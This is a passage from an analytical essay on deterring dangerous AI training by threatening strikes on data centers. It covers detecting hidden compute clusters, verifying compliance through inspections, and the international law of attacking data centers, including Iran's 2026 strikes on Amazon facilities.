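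Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish this from decentralized training, in which many contributors pool their computers. They warn that both could make training harder to detect and shut down, though they think export controls would still be useful. Decentralized projects are far behind the frontier. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI reports that these projects are growing about twentyfold a year, but thinks they are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading developers this decade.

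Small sites may also be detectable, at least by the government of the country they are in. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied how an American regulator could use electricity data to look for them. Even a cluster of 16 H100s uses about as much power as 20 households, and does so day and night, whereas most businesses use much less when they close. Electricity companies already find smaller hidden loads. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and the power company cut the theft by more than 80%, partly by comparing the electricity it sent into each part of the network with what its meters recorded.

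A cluster that shares a meter with a large electricity user is harder to find, because electricity records can only narrow down where to look. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need roughly as many inspections as it now makes for workplace safety, about 30,000 a year. A government that wants to enforce a limit at home could manage that. But this approach does not help a foreign rival that has no access to the records, or a treaty partner who suspects that the government itself is hiding the cluster.

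A foreign rival would mostly have to rely on satellites and public information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with company information and permits, and found enough discrepancies to conclude that nobody should rely on official accounts alone. Satellite images are therefore a useful check on sites that people already know about. However, Epoch AI's researchers admit in 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* that they may miss obscure sites, and that many smaller sites could add up to significant computing power.

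A threat of strikes would be more likely to produce smaller, slower secret projects than to drive today's largest projects underground intact. The secret projects would be run by governments that can make or stockpile chips and don't need outside investors. Someone who mainly wants to delay superintelligence might count this as a partial success. But a small secret project becomes more dangerous as training methods improve, and by then its rivals may have lost the ability to find it.

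### If only missiles are left

AI companies have good reasons to keep out spies and hackers, since anyone who steals a model's weights can use the model. *Against racing to AGI* described how better security creates a problem for MAIM, because rivals who can no longer sabotage a project quietly are left with only missiles. Better security also deprives rivals of reassuring information. An informant inside a laboratory might report that a project they feared was going badly, but observers outside would see only a huge building that uses more electricity every month.

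This objection assumes that a rival with only missiles left would use them. But bombing a nuclear power is so dangerous that the rival might well do nothing, in which case better security would end deterrence without starting a war. A government that expects to become poorer and less influential will probably accept the loss, while one that expects to be conquered or killed may not. Leaving missiles as the only option therefore becomes more dangerous as governments take superintelligence more seriously, which is what most advocates of these threats want them to do.

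As a partial solution, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states add shared methods to the ones they use alone, with verification alongside espionage and a joint off-switch alongside sabotage. They think this would make MAIM more stable. A company could then lock out foreign spies while admitting inspectors whom both governments had approved. But governments would have to set this up before developers tightened security, because a developer that has already shut out all outsiders has less reason to bargain.

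### The trade-off between detection and disclosure

Inspection has its own problem, which Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, analyzed in 2023. An arms-control agreement has to give each side enough information to detect cheating, but inspectors who gather it may also discover military weaknesses and commercial secrets. How severe this trade-off is depends on two features of the technology:

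- Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It is low if the two look alike, come from the same factories and development work, operate in similar places, or if an owner can quickly convert one into the other.
- Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is everywhere, an inspector who comes to look at one use will see many others.

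| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects for an agreement, as with long-range ballistic missiles | Possible with limited inspections or none, as with warships |
| Hard to distinguish | Possible with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | "Dead zone", as with anti-satellite weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 military technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost everything in the dead zone, including anti-satellite weapons. By the 1970s many ordinary spacecraft could also damage satellites, so only inspections could show what a spacecraft was for. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that information disclosed in such inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

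They put AI in the dead zone too, because a military AI system may look just like a civilian one except in its code, which governments would not want to show.

In one of their examples, inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check that it is not making armed drones. They also learn where the country could build armed drones during a war, and their government can use that knowledge to plan airstrikes or sabotage. A register of AI clusters, like the one MIRI's draft treaty requires, would be similarly useful to an air force.

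Governments have reason to take this danger seriously. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed targets in Iraq that included Saddam Hussein's security services. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the same services, and the inspectors never returned under that arrangement.

Vaynman and Volpe's objection is weaker against a limit on training compute, because the limit would apply to military and civilian AI alike. Such a limit would put AI closer to nuclear technology in their scheme, but it would do less to solve the problem of disclosure, since the same data centers serve armies, banks and hospitals.

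A threat to bomb data centers further discourages disclosure. Companies now announce the locations of their data centers in press releases, but under such a threat they would treat those locations as military secrets. This secrecy would hardly matter for the largest sites, because satellites have already found them. Outsiders would lose much more information about small or military sites, where they need inspectors most.

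### Why threats might lead to inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats to make AI work easier to inspect. If a state can credibly threaten to sabotage a rival's AI, it can also demand inspections, and the rival may agree so that nobody mistakes a chatbot service for a superintelligence project. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to show that they were not preparing to attack. They also propose remote sites for AI projects to spare cities, and these sites would be easier to watch.

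This has some historical support. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would use the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty to steal industrial secrets. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the officials also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, and so give Moscow less reason to attack. But West Germany had American troops and an American promise of protection, so showing the Soviet Union its reactors was less risky than it would be for a country that had to defend itself.

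Other cases are less encouraging. In December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Libya agreed to give up its secret nuclear program and admit inspectors, though it had also been trying for years to escape sanctions. In 2011, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea cited Libya as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons. Iraq let inspectors back in under threat of invasion in 2002 but was still invaded the next year.

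What matters to a government deciding whether to admit inspectors is how much safer it will be afterward. Let a be the chance of an attack and D the damage the attack would do, and let S be the cost of the secrets that inspectors learn. Inspection is the better choice if

a(refuse) × D(refuse) > a(inspect) × D(inspect) + S

Suppose that a government that refuses inspectors has a 20% chance of suffering an attack that does 50 units of damage, for an expected loss of 10. If it admits them, an attack would do 80 units of damage, because the attacker would know where to aim, and the loss of secrets would do 3 units of harm even without an attack. If passing the inspection reduces the chance of attack to 5%, the expected loss is 7 and the government should admit them. If the chance falls only to 15%, the expected loss is 15 and it should refuse.

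Making the threat stronger does not solve this. If both chances in the second case double, to 40% and 30%, the government's expected loss is 20 if it refuses inspection and 27 if it accepts, so it still does better by refusing. A threat encourages a government to accept inspection only if it expects its rivals to leave it alone once it passes. This is Pauly's assurance dilemma again, but here the target must also hand over useful military information before it finds out whether the promise to leave it alone was sincere.

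### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Some verification research tries to reduce what inspectors learn. Parshall separates two tasks that nuclear inspectors also face: checking that the declared chips are doing what their owner says (correctness) and checking that there are no undeclared chips (completeness). Most designs that protect secrets deal with correctness.

The simplest check is to measure a data center from outside. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a method that uses only the whole site's power consumption and needs no access to the chips. When the operator wasn't hiding anything, the method recognized training in nearly every five-minute period. The paper also tested eight ways of disguising training and measured how much computing power they wasted. A disguise that wastes enough leaves less computing power for training, so it partly enforces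 the limit even if it goes undetected.

Scher and colleagues would use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access at facilities important to national security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tamper-evident cameras, and checks of building designs to confirm that a declared site has no hidden rooms full of chips. Nuclear inspectors already use both methods.

Koopmanschap and Barten also review methods that examine the training itself. In a proof of training, the developer regularly records a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. Later, an inspector picks a few stretches of the training run and repeats them on computers that both sides trust. If the results match the fingerprints, the developer has probably described the run honestly. Another method builds a license check into the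 chip, so that the chip stops working properly unless a regulator keeps renewing the license. That would reduce the need for visits, but it requires chips that owners cannot tamper with, and today's are probably not secure enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would read a developer's code and commands on site and send out only a verdict, whereas a human inspector might remember a trade secret. They call the idea speculative. The developer would have to be sure that the AI could not secretly send out anything else, and the foreign government would have to be sure that the developer had not altered the AI.

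All these methods leave the target-list problem unsolved, since a power meter or camera has to be installed at a known site. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a partial solution for North Korea's nuclear weapons in 2019. The state would write a complete list of its sites, encrypt each entry, and hand over the encrypted list. It could not change the list afterward, but it would reveal the entries only gradually, as relations improved. If foreign intelligence found a suspicious building, the state could show that the building was on the list by decrypting just that entry. If it could not, it would have been caught cheating.

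The same method could work for AI clusters. If 5% of the entries on a list were false, an inspector who opened 50 at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one false entry. But opening entries can't reveal a site that the state left off the list, so someone would have to find that site another way.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they pay more attention to supervising declared chips than to finding hidden ones, which the two consider the weakest part of most proposals. If hidden sites aren't found, they write, inspectors will see only what each country chooses to show them. Tracking every new chip from the factory would help, since inspectors would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But a government that expects strikes may hide some of its chips before that search, which is a strong reason to begin before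 anyone threatens data centers.

No combination of these methods would remove all doubt, so governments would have to decide how much to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this choice in 1963, when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, while the Soviets, who feared spying, would accept no more than three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that both numbers were political judgments rather than technical ones. The two sides then agreed to ban every kind of test except underground ones, which were the hardest to verify without inspections. An AI agreement might similarly limit only the training runs that outsiders can see. It would be much easier to negotiate, but it would reward anyone who learned to train dangerous models secretly.

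### When governments would hide and when they would open up

A government has the most reason to hide its work if the red line is so low or so vague that ordinary commercial computing might cross it. It will also want to hide if the country making the threat is still training its own models, since passing an inspection would leave it exposed to a rival that was getting stronger. Hiding is easiest for a state that makes its own chips and controls its press. American companies would find it hard because they need permits, investors and thousands of employees who can change jobs. The United States would therefore worry more about secret Chinese sites than China would about secret American ones, even if neither country had any.

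Inspection is more attractive if frontier training still needs very large sites, because an owner loses little by declaring a site that everyone can already see. It is also more attractive if the inspectors answer to a body that the threatening state does not control, and if countries that passed earlier inspections came to no harm. The threat should apply only to refusing inspection or breaking an agreed limit. Under MAIM, a state that passed an inspection might still be attacked later because its progress had alarmed another state, so it would gain less by cooperating.

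In a note to their chapter in the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Volpe add that an agreement can survive the temptation to cheat only if nobody can keep a secret lead for long and such a lead is not worth very much. These conditions fit a world in which AI improves gradually and rivals soon catch up. MAIM's proponents and MIRI both fear a world in which a few months of secret work could decide the race. If they are right, inspections would be most valuable when governments had the strongest reasons to evade them, and a threat of force would deter secret work only if it made hiding more dangerous than losing the race.

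## Would bombing a data center be lawful?

A coalition that bombed a data center would have to justify the attack under two bodies of law. One determines when a state may use force against another. The other limits what armed forces may attack once they are fighting, and it binds both sides, whoever started the war. Complying with one does not excuse breaking the other, so a country acting in self-defense can still commit a war crime.

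### Self-defense before anyone attacks

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. To deter AI training, Yudkowsky wants a coalition to announce in advance what it would bomb, and MAIM's proponents want rivals to explain what would provoke them. If the strikes would be illegal, a more explicit warning would more clearly violate the ban on threats.

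The United Nations Charter allows two exceptions to its ban on the use of force: self-defense and action authorized by the Security Council. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and requires a state that uses it to report to the Council immediately. Some governments take this to mean that a state must wait until it is attacked. Others, including the United States and Britain, think a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, likewise describes self-defense as a response to an "actual or imminent" attack.

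The usual test of imminence comes from an incident in 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and seized and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."

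A training run that has harmed no one fails this test. A run that lasts three months leaves plenty of time to deliberate, and other governments could try sanctions or cut off the supply of chips. It is also unclear who is attacking whom. A company that loses control of its model has caused a terrible accident, whereas an armed attack normally means somebody has used force against the victim. The case for force is somewhat stronger against a government that plans to use the finished model to disarm its enemies. But acquiring a weapon is not an armed attack either. If it were, any state could lawfully have bombed every new nuclear power.

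Some lawyers prefer a looser test that depends less on how soon an attack will come than on whether the defender will get another chance to stop it. Britain's attorney general endorsed a version of this test in 2017, listing factors such as the probability and scale of the attack. The looser test suits AI better because, if an intelligence recursion would take only weeks, the training run might be the last chance to act. But the test still assumes that somebody is going to attack, and Britain continued to reject force against more remote threats.

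Most frontier developers are private companies, which also complicates the legal case for a strike. Several states claim a right to strike armed groups inside a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Terranova (2023), in a law journal note on self-defense and AI, suggests removing the word "unable". Under the existing wording, a coalition might claim that a weak government had failed to control a company on its territory, but it would still need to identify an armed attack by that company.

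### Authorization and the veto

The Security Council can act before an attack occurs. It can declare a situation a threat to the peace, impose sanctions and, if they are inadequate, authorize action "by air, sea, or land forces" under Article 42 of the United Nations Charter. It could in principle authorize a strike on a training run in any country, even if the run had harmed no one and the country had not joined an AI treaty. In 1992 the Council's members declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace, and they could say the same of superintelligence without changing the law.

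Authorization requires nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. This route is therefore realistic only against a country that no permanent member will protect, and only if most of the Council believes the danger is real.

### What the Council said about Osirak

The closest precedent is the UN Security Council's condemnation of Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. *Resolution 487 (1981)*, adopted twelve days after the attack, called it a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole system of nuclear inspections, since Iraq had accepted inspectors and the IAEA had found nothing wrong. The Council told Israel not to repeat the attack or threaten to, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and asked Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. All 15 Council members, including the United States, voted in favor.

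The resolution imposed no penalty and did not specify what would have made such an attack lawful. In the debate, the British ambassador said there had been no "instant or overwhelming necessity" for self-defense, a phrase close to Webster's. The American ambassador objected only that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Her reasoning would more easily justify a strike after diplomacy had failed.

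Yudkowsky cited Osirak as something close to a precedent for striking a country outside an agreement, but as a legal precedent it counts against him. A coalition could point out that its target, unlike Iraq, had refused inspection. But everyone in 1981 agreed that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city, while governments disagree about whether training an AI could kill anyone.

The Security Council has since condemned neither Israel's 2007 strike on Syria nor the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025. That does not mean the strikes were lawful, because the United States could have vetoed any condemnation. But a government with an ally that holds a veto might expect to escape formal censure.

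### Whether a treaty can permit a strike

A treaty cannot override the Charter, but a state can consent to foreign military action on its territory. Iraq did so in 2014, when it asked for American help against the Islamic State. Members of the African Union have consented in advance, by agreeing that the union may intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity.

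The clause on force in the draft by Scher and colleagues might work similarly between members. But the African Union's assembly has to approve an intervention, while the draft lets any member decide for itself. A government can also generally withdraw its consent, and would presumably do so if bombers were approaching its largest data center. Lawyers would then argue over whether consent given years earlier still counted.

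The draft would give members no new right to attack a country that never joined. Members would agree that self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions", but their agreement cannot settle what Article 51 means for other countries. For a country that has withdrawn, Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea, which had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed those sanctions, and they did not authorize anyone to bomb North Korea.

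Scher and colleagues also mention two options that would be much easier to defend legally. The United States and China could install switches in their chip clusters that let either country permanently shut off the other's. They could also keep important AI facilities in third countries, which could confiscate them if a member left the treaty. A government would not need a right to use force to press a switch that the other side had agreed to install.

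### When a data center is a lawful target

Once a war has begun, the legality of the war no longer affects which objects the two sides may attack. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, sets out the rules. An attacker may strike only a military objective, which is an object that meets two conditions:

- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
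- Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

Everything else is a civilian object. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the object as civilian. Even when the target is military, the expected harm to civilians and civilian property must not be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and the attacker must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

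These rules concern a target's contribution to a war, so a company training a model for ordinary customers is running a civilian facility, even if the model might kill everyone. A strike to enforce a worldwide ban meant to protect all of humanity would therefore be harder to justify than a strike on a rival's military AI project. A coalition might argue that superintelligence is inherently a weapon, but Yudkowsky mainly fears a system that nobody intends to use as one.

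The lawfulness of a strike also depends on its timing. Anthropic built its AI model Claude partly with 500,000 chips at an Amazon data center in Indiana, and Claude later reportedly helped the United States speed up its airstrikes on Iran in 2026. The legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept that a site could become a target if it was currently training a model for use in military operations. Just Security also says that past training is not enough. An enemy already at war with the United States might therefore have a lawful reason to bomb an American training site, but only while that site was contributing to the war.

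### Iran's attacks on Amazon

Lawyers had a real case to examine in March 2026, when Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Iran was at war with the United States and Israel and was not trying to stop anyone from training an AI model.

On March 1, Shahed drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, though it is unclear whether Iran was targeting the site. Customers in the Emirates lost access to banking and food delivery apps. Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5.

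Amazon divides each region into zones so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. But the Bahrain region went completely offline after a second zone failed in April, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. On September 15, Amazon said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Most customers had already moved, some by restoring backups. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that Amazon was still trying to restore the other two Emirati zones.

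Iran gave several reasons for its attacks. State television said the Revolutionary Guards carried out the March strikes "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security points out that an attacker has to establish a target's role before attacking it. In The Intercept's version, Iran wanted to "highlight" the centers' role, which would at least mean that Iran thought it already knew what that role was.

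In July the Revolutionary Guards said they had hit Amazon in Bahrain again, this time in response to American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026) reports a different reason, Amazon's support for the American military's use of AI. A wish to retaliate would not by itself make a data center a lawful target, but supporting military AI could.

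The real motive may have been simpler. Dennis Murphy, a doctoral student in international affairs, suggests in Asia Times that Iran may have wanted to punish the Emirates and unsettle the world economy, or may have hit the data centers because they were large, fragile and undefended. Some of the thousands of missiles and drones Iran launched at the Emirates also hit hotels and airports.

### Where the lawyers agree and differ

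The analysts broadly agree that military use can make a data center a lawful target, and that there is no public evidence that these ones had become lawful targets in that way. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), makes both points. American rules generally require cloud companies to keep government data in the United States or on military premises, so the Gulf sites are less likely to have stored sensitive American files. The sites could still have run AI systems for nearby forces, since a shorter distance means less delay.

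Moffet and Travers conclude that the Iranian attacks were probably war crimes. They lack enough information to judge the strikes on Tehran's data centers but think these too may have been unlawful. Just Security says the Iranian attacks were illegal if the sites had no military use, but that public information is not enough for a firm verdict. This caution seems right, because outsiders do not know what Iranian commanders had been told. But Iran needed good grounds before it attacked, and it has not published any.

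Lawyers disagree more deeply about buildings that serve soldiers and civilians at once, known as dual-use objects.

| Question | More permissive view | Stricter view |
|---|---|---|
| Must an attacker count damage to civilian servers in the same building? | No, the whole building is a military objective | Yes, as harm to civilian property |
| Does lost civilian data count? | No, data is not an object | Yes, data is an object |
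| Does a lost service count? | Only if it leads to injury, death or physical damage | Losing the function of a system may be enough |

The United States and Israel take a more permissive view of attacks on civilian servers than the International Committee of the Red Cross does. This position may work against the United States, because it has the largest AI data centers and many of them serve businesses as well as the government.

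On the stricter view, an attacker should also use a cyberattack instead of a bomb if it would achieve the same thing with less harm. Just Security says that copies of the target's data held elsewhere reduce the military advantage of a strike, and therefore the civilian harm it can justify. UNIDIR, however, would judge the advantage without regard to backups. If Just Security is right, it would be harder to justify attacking a training run whose weights were safely stored in another country.

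Governments must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from attack, and Moffet and Travers think this means keeping military computing in separate buildings. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warns that shared commercial clouds make civilian infrastructure a more plausible target.

### Would a risk of extinction change the law?

Supporters of a strike can argue that these rules were written for dangers that leave survivors. Webster could ask a country to wait until an attack was imminent because it could usually still fight back, but nobody could respond after an extinction. The ICJ has shown some sympathy for extreme cases. In 1996 it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defense when its survival was at stake.

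They could also plead necessity, a rule that sometimes excuses an otherwise illegal act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground in international waters off Cornwall. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before more of it reached the coast, and nobody protested. The ICJ said in 1997, in a dispute over dams on the Danube, that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable.

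That standard would fit Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe, but not a government's estimate of a 5% chance. A state cannot plead necessity if it helped to create the danger. This would probably rule out a country that was racing to build the same technology, while a coalition that had stopped its own large training runs would have a better claim. Necessity also does not excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules of international law, which most lawyers think include the ban on aggression. Bombing the *Torrey Canyon* did not raise this problem, because the ship was abandoned and the bombing was not an attack on Liberia.

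*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI that might cause extinction. If so, a government that allowed a reckless training run would be breaking international law. Other states could respond with countermeasures such as sanctions, but the law of countermeasures does not permit force.

The main objection to a new exception is that any state could use it against any rival. China could cite American AI executives' warnings about extinction to justify bombing the data centers in Abilene and Memphis. A UN panel considered preventive war in 2004 and said such cases belonged before the Security Council, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all." The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that governments are already eroding the limits on force. It notes that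 the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators had agreed to keep talking.

A narrower exception might reduce the danger of abuse. It could require the attackers to stop their own large training runs, offer the target an inspection and convince a body that included neutral countries that the attack was justified. But governments that could agree on all this might also be able to get Security Council approval, unless a permanent member was the target or its protector.

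A coalition could instead admit that its strike was illegal and ask the world to excuse it. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without Security Council approval, and an independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". Someone convinced that a training run would kill everyone would probably accept that verdict. But treating an act as a one-time exception does not stop others from copying it, and Russia later cited Kosovo to defend annexing Crimea.
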